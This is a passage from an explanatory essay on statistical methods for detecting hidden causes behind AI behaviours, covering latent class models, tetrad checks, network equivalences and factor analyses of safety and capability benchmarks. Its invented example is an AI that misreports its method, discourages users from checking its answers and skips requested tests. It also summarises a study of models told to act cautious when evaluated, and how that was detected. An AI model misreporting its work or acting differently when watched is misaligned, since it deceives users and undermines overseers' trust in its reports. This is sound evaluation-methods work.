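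They also give no fixed rule for how small a noise variance must be to count as zero. Gilligan-Lee, Hart and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging directed causal discovery to detect latent common causes*, explain why the boundary is unclear. Any model in which X causes Y has an equivalent in which a hidden variable, equal to X, causes both. Their own method does not assume additive noise, though it too assumes that the noise is small. It fits a curve through the data, treats position along the curve as the candidate cause, and uses an existing algorithm to test the causal direction between the candidate and each score. If the test indicates that the candidate causes both scores, they infer a common cause. If the direction between the candidate and X is ambiguous, they infer that the candidate is X itself.

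Behaviour rates violate the additive noise model because the size of the noise in an estimated rate depends on the true rate, and therefore on any hidden cause that changes it. If an evaluator estimates a prompt's success rate from 20 answers, the estimate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, but only 5 when it is 5%. More answers per prompt make the noise smaller but don't remove this dependence. Continuous scores for a single answer, such as its length, may suit the model better.

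### Generalised likelihood and minimum entropy

Instead of restricting the form of the cause, an evaluator can choose a rule for picking one solution from the family. *The most likely common cause* takes this approach for cases where a common cause certainly exists and the number of its states is known. Ordinary likelihood adds up the probability of each observation over the states of the cause, and it gives every solution the same score. The generalised version raises each of these probabilities to a power β before adding them:

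L = (1/β) × Σ P(a, b) ln Σ P(a, b, c)^β

The outer sum runs over the cells of the table and the inner sum over the states of the cause. When β is slightly below 1, the tie breaks and the rule selects the solution that leaves the most uncertainty about the cause once both behaviours are known, so the evaluator assumes as little as possible beyond the data.

The paper applies this to Reichenbach's geysers, with invented frequencies. The two geysers spout together 10% of the time, each spouts alone 1% of the time, and both are quiet the remaining 88%. The rule selects a cause that is present 11.3% of the time. Each geyser spouts with probability 94.1% when the cause is present and 0.4% when it is absent.

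Minimum entropy favours the opposite kind of solution, one in which the cause varies as little as possible. For the geysers, it selects a cause that is present 10.0% of the time and always makes both spout. These two answers are close, but mainly because the geysers are so strongly correlated that every two-state cause must be present between 10.0% and 12.1% of the time. In the invented example, where the data allow far more, the rules disagree:

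| | Geysers | Solving and misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Values of c that fit the data | 10.0% to 12.1% | 16% to 60% |
| Generalised likelihood, β just below 1 | 11.3% | 44% |
| Minimum entropy | 10.0% | 16% |

From the same table, generalised likelihood gives a cause that is present on 44% of prompts and raises the success rate from about 14% to 74% and the misreporting rate from about 6% to 60%. Minimum entropy gives the rare trigger, which makes both behaviours certain on 16% of prompts. An evaluator using the first rule would therefore look for a common, moderately strong influence, while one using the second would look for a rare trigger.

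A small change can reverse the answer either rule gives. With β above 1 instead of below it, generalised likelihood selects a cause identical to one of the two behaviours. For positively correlated yes-or-no behaviours, minimum entropy selects the rare trigger if the model shows neither behaviour on more prompts than it shows both, and the common precondition if it shows both on more prompts. An evaluator could therefore change the selection from the common precondition to the rare trigger just by adding prompts on which the model shows neither behaviour.

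*The most likely common cause* argues against minimum entropy on the ground that a common cause should predict each effect better than the other effect does. The rare trigger fails this test in one direction, because its absence predicts failure no better than an accurate report of the model's method does. The model solves 29% of tasks in either case. The argument supports one definition of a good explanation, but a real mechanism needn't satisfy that definition.

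### Are mechanisms in a neural network simple?

*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) gives a general argument for simplicity, proposing that true causal descriptions tend to be shorter than false ones. The length of a description is measured by the shortest program that could produce it. For example, suppose a measurement has two peaks, and a yes-or-no variable predicts which peak a case falls under. If the yes-or-no variable is the cause, it only has to shift the measurement up or down to explain the two peaks, but if the measurement is the cause, its two peaks remain unexplained.

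That kind of simplicity differs from having few states or low entropy. If a model's behaviour depends on the number of digits in an arithmetic problem, the rule is short but the cause has many states. Entropy depends on the prompts as well as the model. The same switch for detecting shortcuts has 1 bit of entropy if half the prompts contain a shortcut and 0.08 bits if 1% do.

We have some reason to expect a hidden cause to have few states where a model makes a discrete choice, such as whether to refuse a task or call a tool. But the internal activations behind that choice are long lists of numbers that can vary continuously, and many partial influences may combine in them. Training rewards good outputs, which doesn't imply that each mechanism has fewer states than an evaluator's rubric has grades. Simplicity also wouldn't favour a common cause over direct influence, since the network could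 just as easily learn a simple intermediate step. An evaluator who relies on any of these assumptions therefore needs evidence for it from the model under study.

### FoundCause

Another approach trains a neural network on many artificial datasets whose causes are known, so that it learns which statistical patterns tend to accompany a hidden cause. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with a network of about 139 million parameters. The network takes a table of measurements on several variables and estimates, for each pair, the probability that one directly causes the other and the probability that they share a hidden cause. The artificial datasets replace an explicit assumption, because they determine which causal patterns the network treats as typical.

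Blöbaum and colleagues measure success at finding confounded pairs, meaning pairs with a hidden common cause, by the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged pairs that really are confounded, with recall, the share of confounded pairs that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect method has an F1 of 1, and low precision or low recall reduces the score. On 40 new datasets from the same generator as its training data, FoundCause had an F1 of 0.299. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs it flagged as confounded were not (precision 0.379), and it missed about three-quarters of the confounded pairs (recall 0.246). The two other methods in the comparison did worse, with F1 scores of 0.197 and 0.111.

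The researchers then took 14 benchmark datasets, some real and some partly simulated, and hid a random 15% of the variables in each. Only 1.9% of the remaining pairs were confounded. FoundCause's average F1 fell to 0.087, compared with 0.064 and 0.052 for the other two methods. Its lead came from two datasets, and without them it had the lowest average of the three. Flagging every pair as confounded would have given an average F1 of 0.097, based on the pair counts that Blöbaum and colleagues publish. FoundCause still ranked confounded pairs somewhat better than chance. Its average precision, a measure of ranking quality, was 0.115, compared with about 0.05 for a random order.

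Blöbaum and colleagues also ran FoundCause on the benchmark datasets with the hidden variables restored. It flagged 19.0% of pairs, compared with 19.2% when the variables were hidden, and found almost the same share of the pairs in question. They conclude that a flag indicates at most that two variables share a cause, which may or may not already be in the data.

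## Do three or more behaviours identify the cause, and does a good fit make it real?

A third yes-or-no behaviour can resolve much of the ambiguity that remains after using finer scores and assuming simplicity. Three behaviours can occur in eight combinations, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so seven of the frequencies are free. A two-state cause that screens the behaviours off from one another has seven unknowns: how often it is present, and the rate of each behaviour with and without it. Statisticians call this a latent class model, and the behaviours its indicators. The seven equations have a single solution, apart from the choice of which state to call "present", although having as many equations as unknowns doesn't always guarantee one.

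### Solving for the cause

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example also records whether the model discourages the user from checking its answer (D). The model does so on 220 of the 1,000 prompts.

| | Discourages checking (D) | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves and misreports | 122 | 78 | 200 |
| Only solves | 26 | 174 | 200 |
| Only misreports | 21 | 79 | 100 |
| Neither | 51 | 449 | 500 |
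| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

As before, K is a covariance. Before rounding, the table gives K(AB) = 0.08, K(AD) = 0.06 and K(BD) = 0.0768. The solution also needs the third central moment, M, which is 0.0288 here. To calculate M, we score each behaviour on each prompt as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, subtract that behaviour's overall rate, multiply the three results for each prompt and average the products over all prompts. M shows whether A and B go together more strongly on the prompts where D occurs.

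As with two behaviours, the success rate is (1 − c)(a₁ − a₀) above its overall value when the hidden cause is present and c(a₁ − a₀) below it otherwise, and the same holds for B and D. Because the behaviours are independent within each state, we can multiply these differences, and if Δ stands for (a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)(d₁ − d₀), then

M = c(1 − c)³Δ − (1 − c)c³Δ = c(1 − c)(1 − 2c)Δ

Each covariance is c(1 − c) times two of the three effects, so the product of all three covariances is c³(1 − c)³Δ². Dividing M² by that product removes Δ:

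M² / [K(AB) × K(AD) × K(BD)] = (1 − 2c)² / [c(1 − c)]

In the example, the left side is 2.25. The right side equals 1/[c(1 − c)] − 4, so c(1 − c) is 1/6.25, or 0.16, and c is either 0.2 or 0.8. These are the same solution with the names of the two states swapped. If we call the state in which the behaviours are more common "present", c is 0.2.

The strength of each effect follows from the covariances. For success,

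(a₁ − a₀)² = K(AB) × K(AD) / [K(BD) × c(1 − c)] = 0.39

so the cause raises the success rate by 62.5 percentage points. Since the overall rate is 40%, a₁ must be 0.9 and a₀ 0.275. The same steps give b₁ = 0.94 and b₀ = 0.14 for misreporting, and d₁ = 0.7 and d₀ = 0.1 for discouraging checks. Zwiernik and Smith (2010), in *Tree cumulants and the geometry of binary tree models*, give these formulas in an equivalent form.

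M alone narrows the possible values of c. If the cause were present on exactly half of the prompts, M would be zero however strong the effects were, and if it were present on more than half, M would be negative. The two prompt families (c = 0.5) and the common precondition (c = 0.6) both fitted the two-behaviour table, but neither can produce this M. How common the behaviours are affects the estimate of c only through M and the covariances. Pepe and Janes (2005), who derived the same solution for medical tests in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, found this result puzzling.

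With 1,000 independent prompts, the estimate of c has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which puts the cause on roughly 16% to 24% of prompts. Two behaviours alone allowed anything from 16% to 60%. The rare trigger, at 16%, is still just about possible, but more prompts would now help, and 10,000 would narrow the range to about 19% to 21%. The estimate is much less stable if the cause barely affects one of the behaviours, because the formula then divides by numbers close to zero.

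### Kruskal's theorem

In 1977 Joseph Kruskal published a theorem that covers causes with any number of states. Each of three scores has a table with one row for each state of the cause, giving the probability of every grade in that state. The score's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that, in every set of k rows, no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the cause has r states and the three Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, the joint frequencies determine the probability of each state and all three tables, but not the names of the states.

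For a two-state cause, the ranks must add up to at least 6. A yes-or-no behaviour has a rank of 2 if the cause changes its rate and 1 if it doesn't, so all three behaviours must respond to the cause. For a three-state cause, the ranks must add up to at least 8. Three yes-or-no behaviours can't reach that, but three scores with three grades each can.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, extended this to more behaviours by sorting them into three groups and treating each group as one score. Two yes-or-no behaviours together make a score with four grades, so five behaviours grouped as two, two and one can have ranks of 4, 4 and 2. These add up to the 10 needed for a four-state cause. By this method, three behaviours are enough for two states, five for three or four states, and seven for five to eight states.

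Their result is generic, which means it can fail for special values of the rates, but rates drawn at random have zero probability of being among them. Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns can't replace such a proof. Allman and colleagues cite a three-state cause with four yes-or-no behaviours, which has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, yet infinitely many sets of values produce the same frequencies.

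Statisticians call the exchange of names label swapping. It doesn't change what the solution means, but it can make a calculation wrong. A Bayesian program that switches between the two versions of the example and averages them would report that the cause is present on half of the prompts. A more serious limit is that Allman and colleagues take the number of states as known. An evaluator who assumes two states gets a unique two-state answer, but the theorem doesn't show that two is the right number.

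Two behaviours per cause can be enough to identify the causes when there are several related ones. Suppose one hidden cause affects A and B, and another affects D and E. If the two causes are correlated, D carries some information about the first cause and can serve as its third indicator. Gu (2022), in *Blessing of dependence*, proves that two-state causes with two indicators each are identifiable if and only if they are not independent. An evaluator can check for this dependence by testing whether the behaviours in one pair are correlated with those in the other.

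### A direct link that three behaviours don't reveal

Seven unknowns can usually reproduce seven frequencies exactly, so a perfect fit with three behaviours is weak evidence for the model. The main restriction is that every rate must lie between 0 and 1. The product of the three covariances also can't be negative: if A is positively correlated with both B and D, then B and D must be positively correlated too. Zwiernik and Smith (2009) calculate in *Implicit inequality constraints in a binary tree model* that only 8% of possible three-behaviour tables meet the restrictions. An evaluator who chose the behaviours because they occur together has already met the condition on the signs, so meeting the restrictions is weaker evidence than the 8% figure suggests.

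Standard software still produces output for tables that break the restrictions. Zwiernik and Smith ran a common fitting algorithm from 100 random starting points on a table of 10,000 cases with the wrong combination of signs. Apart from label swapping, the algorithm settled on two quite different causes. Each had at least one rate of exactly 0 or 1, which is a useful warning.

Data on three behaviours cannot confirm that the behaviours are independent of one another given the hidden cause. Suppose that success also influences misreporting directly, and that the cause is present on only 150 prompts. On those prompts, the model solves 90% of the tasks, misreports on 94% whether or not it succeeds, and discourages checking on 90%. On the other 850, it discourages checking on 10% and solves 31% of the tasks, and solving a task raises the misreporting rate from 15% to 28%. These figures reproduce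 all eight counts in the table. An evaluator who assumed there was no direct link would get a good fit and report that the cause is present on 200 prompts instead of 150.

If A and B may be directly linked in any way, they act as a single indicator with four possible values, so the evaluator has only two indicators again. In the example, c could then be anywhere from about 13% to 36%. The narrower range of 16% to 24% accounted only for sampling error and was calculated assuming no direct link.

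Pepe and Janes show how large the error can be, using three hearing tests on 666 people whose true condition was known. The latent class model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, but the true share was 42%. The tests tended to agree even among people with the same true condition, and the model treated this extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. Under the fitted model, two positive results meant impaired hearing. That rule wrongly flagged 42% of the people with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing.

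AI evaluators can use the same algebra to rate graders. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) treats the correct label as the hidden cause and the verdicts of three or more classifiers as its indicators. It recovers how often each classifier is right from the verdicts alone, provided that the classifiers make independent errors and more than half do better than chance. Language models used as judges can share mistakes, as in the nine-judge study described earlier, and their errors are then not independent, so they will look more accurate than they are.

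### What a fourth behaviour adds

Four yes-or-no behaviours have 16 combinations and so 15 free frequencies, while a model with a two-state cause has nine unknowns. That leaves six degrees of freedom, so the frequencies must satisfy six independent equations if the model is right. For instance, any three of the four behaviours should give the same value of c.

The oldest of these checks uses only covariances. Let E be a fourth behaviour, skipping a test that the prompt asked for, which the cause raises from 10% to 60%. Each covariance is c(1 − c) multiplied by two of the effects, so however one pairs up the four behaviours, the product of the two covariances contains all four effects and comes out the same:

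| Pairing | One shared cause | Cause plus a direct link from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| K(AB) × K(DE) | 0.00384 | 0.00408 |
| K(AD) × K(BE) | 0.00384 | 0.00288 |
| K(AE) × K(BD) | 0.00384 | 0.00288 |

The differences between these products are called tetrad differences, and they are all zero when there is one shared cause. The last column uses the 150-prompt version of the example. The three-behaviour table was the same in both versions, but with E added, the product that includes K(AB) differs from the others.

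The pattern does not identify what produced it. The same pattern would appear if the direct link ran between D and E instead, because K(DE) is in the same product. It would also appear if one hidden cause produced A and B while a related one produced D and E. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) notes that adding a direct link to a one-cause model of four indicators makes it indistinguishable from a model with two hidden causes.

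Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets of results from four medical tests, with tests 1 and 2 always linked among people with the disease. They then fitted a model that left out the link. Plots of the leftover correlations flagged the linked pair only 12% of the time, but flagged tests 3 and 4, which had no link, 65% of the time. The model seems to account for the strong correlation between tests 1 and 2 by overestimating their accuracy, so the misfit shows up elsewhere. Standard tests of overall fit detected a problem in about two-thirds of cases. An evaluator who added a direct link wherever the leftover correlation was largest would often add it in the wrong place.

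Vanishing tetrads don't prove that there is one cause either. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) explains that all three products are still equal if one hidden cause produces A, B and D and another produces E, however the two causes are related. Methods that search for several hidden causes therefore need more indicators. The method in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) requires at least three for each hidden cause and assumes that each indicator has only one hidden cause.

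The check can also fail when there is just one cause. It assumes that the expected value of each indicator is a linear function of the cause, as *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) points out. A two-state cause always meets this condition, since a straight line can pass through any two points. If the cause is continuous and the behaviours are yes-or-no, their rates have to level off near 0% and 100%, so they can't be linear in the cause, and the tetrads need not vanish exactly.

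An evaluator can always make a badly fitting two-state model fit by adding enough states. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) notes that leftover dependence disappears once every possible combination of answers has its own state, if not sooner. For four yes-or-no behaviours, that means 16 states, and such a model only lists the data. A good fit is evidence that the states are real only if the evaluator fixed their number beforehand, or if the model also predicts behaviours that weren't used to choose it.

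### Three mechanisms for the same table

Even when a statistical model passes every such check, the cause it identifies may not be a mechanism in the AI model. In the earlier example, a slangy tone misled the grader on 100 of 1,000 answers. With three or more independent behaviours, each really present in 20% of answers, the latent class solution would be c = 0.1, with rates of 100% and 20%. All the tetrads would vanish, and the shared cause would be real, but it would be the grader's error on slangy answers.

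There may also be no common cause. Suppose an AI shows all three behaviours on 200 of 1,000 prompts, none of them on another 200, and each of the six mixed combinations on 100. At least three mechanisms can produce these counts.

- **A common cause.** A hidden state is present on half of the prompts. Each behaviour occurs independently with a probability of 72% when it is present and 28% when it is absent.
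- **Mutual influence.** The model revises its work many times, reconsidering one behaviour at a time. If the other two agree, it follows them with probability 2/3, and if they differ it is equally likely to go either way.
- **Selection.** The three behaviours are independent and each occurs on half of 1,600 prompts. Someone keeps every prompt on which all three agree and half of the rest.

An agent that rereads and edits its own drafts could work like the second mechanism. In a single pass, later text can't affect earlier text, but influence in one direction is enough to produce the same table. This happens if the first behaviour is a coin toss, the second matches it 60% of the time, and the third follows the 2/3 rule.

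Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove that this kind of equivalence holds for whole families of models of yes-or-no data. Write each behaviour xᵢ as +1 if it occurs and −1 if it doesn't, and let s be their sum. In the simplest model of mutual influence, which physicists developed for magnets, the probability of a combination is proportional to

exp(Σ δᵢxᵢ + s²/2)

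The number δᵢ reflects how readily behaviour i occurs without the others. Expanding s² gives a product xᵢxⱼ for every pair, so combinations in which the behaviours agree are more likely, even though the model has no hidden variable.

The proof turns on an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used for this purpose. In a convenient scaling it is

exp(s²/2) = (1/√2π) ∫ exp(sθ − θ²/2) dθ

To see why it holds, rewrite the exponent on the right as s²/2 − (θ − s)²/2. The first part doesn't involve θ, and the second describes a bell curve whose area is √2π wherever its centre lies. Substituting the integral for exp(s²/2) makes the probability proportional to

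∫ exp(−θ²/2) × exp(x₁(δ₁ + θ)) × exp(x₂(δ₂ + θ)) × … dθ

The formula no longer contains products of pairs. For any fixed θ, it has a separate factor for each behaviour, so the behaviours are independent once θ is known. This is the Rasch model, which psychologists use to score exams. In that setting, θ is the person's ability and δᵢ is the easiness of question i. Rewriting the formula introduced the "ability" without adding anything to the mechanism.

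Selection can also produce the same formula. If the behaviours are initially independent and each case is kept with a probability proportional to exp(s²/2), the remaining cases follow it, because selecting on a common effect of the behaviours creates a correlation between them.

In more realistic networks, some pairs influence each other more than others, which gives the Ising model from physics. Kruis and Maris show that one can split the table of pairwise strengths into a sum of squares like s², one for each non-zero eigenvalue, and then apply Kac's identity to turn each square into a separate hidden variable. A good fit with a single factor therefore rules out many networks, because it requires the pairwise strengths to follow a simple pattern, but it can't rule out the network that has that pattern.

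Some tables do favour one explanation. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, describe a chain in which the first variable is linked to the second and the second to the third, so the outer two are independent once the middle one is known. A hidden cause of all three would normally leave the outer two correlated, because the middle variable is only an imperfect sign of the cause. If, once misreporting was known, whether the AI succeeded was independent of whether it discouraged checks, the evaluator would have good reason to doubt that one hidden cause produced all three.

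### Thomson's model and mutualism

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a good fit to a single-cause model shows that the cause is real. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a single general ability, now called g. Vanishing tetrads became the standard evidence for g, but in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that they could arise without any general ability.

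Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small independent elements and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests are correlated because they happen to share some elements. If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another a fraction q, they share about pq of them, and if each element contributes equally, their correlation is about √(pq). Take four tests that use 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the elements. The correlations are about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the first two tests and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the last two, and their product is 0.168. The other two ways of pairing the tests give the same product, so the tetrads vanish and a single factor fits.

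Thomson's model is consistent with Reichenbach's principle, because every shared element is a common cause of the tests that use it. But there may be thousands of these elements, each with little effect. Something similar could be true of a neural network, where a behaviour may depend on many components and share some of them with other behaviours largely by chance. In that case, an evaluator who found one strong factor would not find a single component responsible for it.

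The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by development. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another to grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. In the model each ability ends up at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j contributes to it. Suppose there are four abilities, their Kᵢ are independent and equally variable, and each ability gains a tenth of the level of every other. All of them then have a correlation of about 0.27 with one another, and a single factor fits perfectly.

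For AI, mutualism is more plausible as an explanation of how abilities develop during training than of how a model produces a single answer. Learning to follow long arguments might help a model learn both mathematics and programming, and models that had more of this training would be better at both. After training, the weights are fixed and the abilities no longer help one another grow, but the two skills would still be correlated across models, even if no model used a shared mechanism for them.

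### Are latent variables real?

Kruis and Maris conclude that the three versions are one model with three interpretations. They think this may explain why factor models have succeeded even where they are implausible as theories, and they give depression as an example. Questionnaires about its symptoms fit a model with one general factor well. This suggests that an underlying condition causes all the symptoms, but symptoms that cause one another could produce similar data without a hidden cause. Poor sleep leads to tiredness, for instance, and Epskamp and colleagues describe how tiredness could lower self-esteem and lead to brooding, which makes sleep worse.

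Realists about latent variables accept the mathematics but deny that it makes the hidden variable a fiction. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that using these models consistently requires realism. A researcher who says that an estimate of someone's ability is too high, or will improve with more questions, is assuming that the ability has a true value and is not just a summary of the answers. They were more cautious about causation, holding that a factor that explains differences between people need not correspond to any process within one person. Borsboom later became a leading advocate of network models and co-wrote *Network Psychometrics*.

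If the equivalence were an argument against hidden causes, it would also seem to rule out causes that nobody doubts. For example, if we recorded each day whether each of four imprecise thermometers in a room read above 20°C, a model of mutual influence might fit the results, and so might a model of selection. Yet we'd still think the thermometers agree because of the room's temperature. We believe in temperature because of everything else we know about it, including what happens when someone lights a fire. So it seems that a good fit can't establish a hidden cause by itself, but that equivalent models don't count against a cause for which there is other evidence.

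A variable from outside the model can provide such evidence. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) points out that if a hidden cause produces the indicators, anything else that is correlated with them only through that cause must be related to all of them in fixed proportions. In the invented example, the cause raises success by 62.5 points, misreporting by 80 and discouraging checks by 60. Suppose misreporting is 16 points more common on programming prompts than on others, and the subject matters only because it changes how often the cause is present. Success must then be 12.5 points more common on programming prompts, and discouraging checks 12 points more common. A different pattern would mean that the subject affects some behaviours by another route, or that the assumption of a single hidden cause is wrong, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities.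 A change that the evaluator makes to prompts chosen at random is a better outside variable than task difficulty, which affects the success rate directly.

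## What have factor analyses of AI evaluations found?

Several research teams have looked for hidden causes by treating AI models as test-takers. They ask how few hidden variables could account for the correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule). Capability scores are so closely correlated that one factor can explain most of their variation. Explaining safety scores takes at least two factors, and measures of whether a model recognises a test barely correlate with one another. Nearly all of these correlations are calculated across models, so the factors describe how models differ and need not exist inside any one of them.

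### From a table of scores to factors

The starting point is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Factor analysis assumes that each score, once standardised, is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error that belongs to that benchmark alone:

score on benchmark j = λⱼ₁ × factor 1 + λⱼ₂ × factor 2 + … + error

The weights are called loadings. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst can recover the loadings from the correlations. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 is 0.81, the square of the first loading. This is the same algebra used to identify a two-state cause from three behaviours, applied to a continuous cause. The factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three scores. Most studies report the average,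 here about 65%, as "variance explained".

With two or more factors, the loadings are not unique. Suppose one benchmark loads 0.8 on the first factor and 0 on the second, and another does the reverse. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, both benchmarks load 0.57 on a general factor, and they load +0.57 and −0.57 on a second factor that represents a trade-off between them. Both versions imply the same correlations among all the benchmarks, including a correlation of zero between these two. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether models have two separate abilities or one general ability and a trade-off. Analysts usually choose the rotation that gives each benchmark few large loadings, because those factors are easier to name. Some rotations also let the factors correlate.

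Item response theory works with individual questions instead of total scores. In its two-parameter version,

P(model passes the question) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. If every question has the same a, this is the Rasch model again. On a safety benchmark, "passing" just means giving the response that the benchmark rewards. Often that is a refusal, so the "ability" may be nothing more than a readiness to refuse.

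Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. Many rules use the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which measure how much variance lies along each direction. An eigenvalue of 1 equals the variance of one benchmark, and Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above that. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random data. Other rules use fit indices. RMSEA measures how badly the model reproduces the correlations, and a value below 0.06 counts as good. CFI compares the model with one that assumes no correlations, and a value of 0.95 or more counts as good.

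### Models as a population

These rules treat the models as independent draws, like people picked at random for a survey. But developers release models in families, retrain one another's models and train on much of the same internet text. Suppose two developers contribute 60 models each. The first developer's models average 70 on each of several refusal and truthfulness benchmarks, and the second's average 30. Among each developer's models, scores on different benchmarks are independent and have a standard deviation of 10. Across all 120 models, any two of the benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, and a factor analysis would find a strong "safety" factor. That factor reflects a real common cause, the developer, but there may be nothing inside any of the models that links refusal to truthfulness.

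Model families also make a sample look larger than it is. With eight unrelated benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue that chance produces is typically about 1.4 for 134 independent models and about 1.9 for 30. If 134 related models carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, parallel analysis sets its threshold too low and may keep a factor that is only noise.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) doubts that models form a statistical population. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would introduce selection bias, and the population changes so quickly that a factor may not be reproducible. Models also have a known design parameter, size, that strongly affects most scores, and people have no comparable parameter.

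A well-supported factor is therefore evidence for the first of the three claims about a hidden cause in the first section, that the scores share some cause. This claim is easy to satisfy, since a developer's policy, common training data or model size could each be that cause. The loadings are evidence about the second claim, which concerns the cause's strength, but only relative to the models in the sample. This kind of data can't establish the third claim, that the cause is a particular mechanism inside a model.

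### Refusing, over-refusing and telling the truth

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 prompts. Five of the benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB) test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA tests whether its answers are true, and Health-ORSC covers health requests whose harm depends on context. They fitted the two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models that had a valid score for every retained prompt.

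The eight benchmarks do not measure a single trait called safety. One factor explains 47% of the variance and fits badly (RMSEA 0.32). Two factors explain 69% (CFI 0.88), and three explain 77% (CFI 0.97). Parallel analysis also supports three factors, but a variant of it supports two, and RMSEA doesn't reach the "good" range with any number of factors. When the researchers skipped the benchmark-level step and fitted the individual prompts directly, two factors gave the best BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They describe their results with three factors but treat only "at least two" as robust.

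The clearest factor is refusal strictness. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and each correlates with ability on OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A single refusal threshold that varies between models would produce this pattern, and it may be the most plausible candidate for a shared mechanism in these studies.

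But the scores don't establish such a threshold. Developers who train on many examples of refusals could instead be strengthening two separate habits at once. Seven developers supplied 122 of the 192 models, 36 of them from Alibaba, and the list includes versions of Meta's Llama that Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek retrained.

The second factor, truthfulness, has a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, which gives no support to the idea that one hidden trait makes models both strict and truthful. But the two factors are less cleanly separated than this suggests. AHB belongs with the refusal benchmarks, yet abilities on AHB and TruthfulQA have a correlation of −0.56, which would be close to zero if each benchmark reflected only its own factor. Truthfulness is also based on just two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test refusals. The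 correlation of 0.52 between them fixes the product of their loadings but not the individual loadings, which could be 0.72 and 0.72 or 0.90 and 0.58. To the extent that truthfulness is separate from the other factors, the rest of the table can't be used to determine the individual loadings.

AdvBench and Health-ORSC define the third factor, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm. They are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, which searches an answer for set phrases. AdvBench tests for much the same refusals as HarmBench, so the shared scoring method is at least as plausible an explanation for the grouping as a shared sensitivity to context. Rescoring both benchmarks with a language model would test this.

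One part of the study does concern hidden causes within a single model. The researchers used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every HarmBench prompt in some runs, only to the model's weakest category of harm in others, and only when a trigger phrase appeared in the rest. They looked for improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy items while passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, they caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of those where the instruction always applied.

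That last figure fits Reichenbach's formula, in which a cause that is always present creates no correlation between behaviours. The researchers had to compare a model with its own earlier results to detect constant caution, and this comparison flagged 84% of those runs. Within one model, then, an odd pattern of answers is evidence that something switched on and off between prompts, but it doesn't identify what.

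### One capability factor or several

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used capability benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explains 75% of the variance. Every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on it. With a factor this strong, two typical benchmarks have a correlation of about 0.75.

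Other teams have found more factors:

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 sets of reasoning puzzles | Parallel analysis | 5 |

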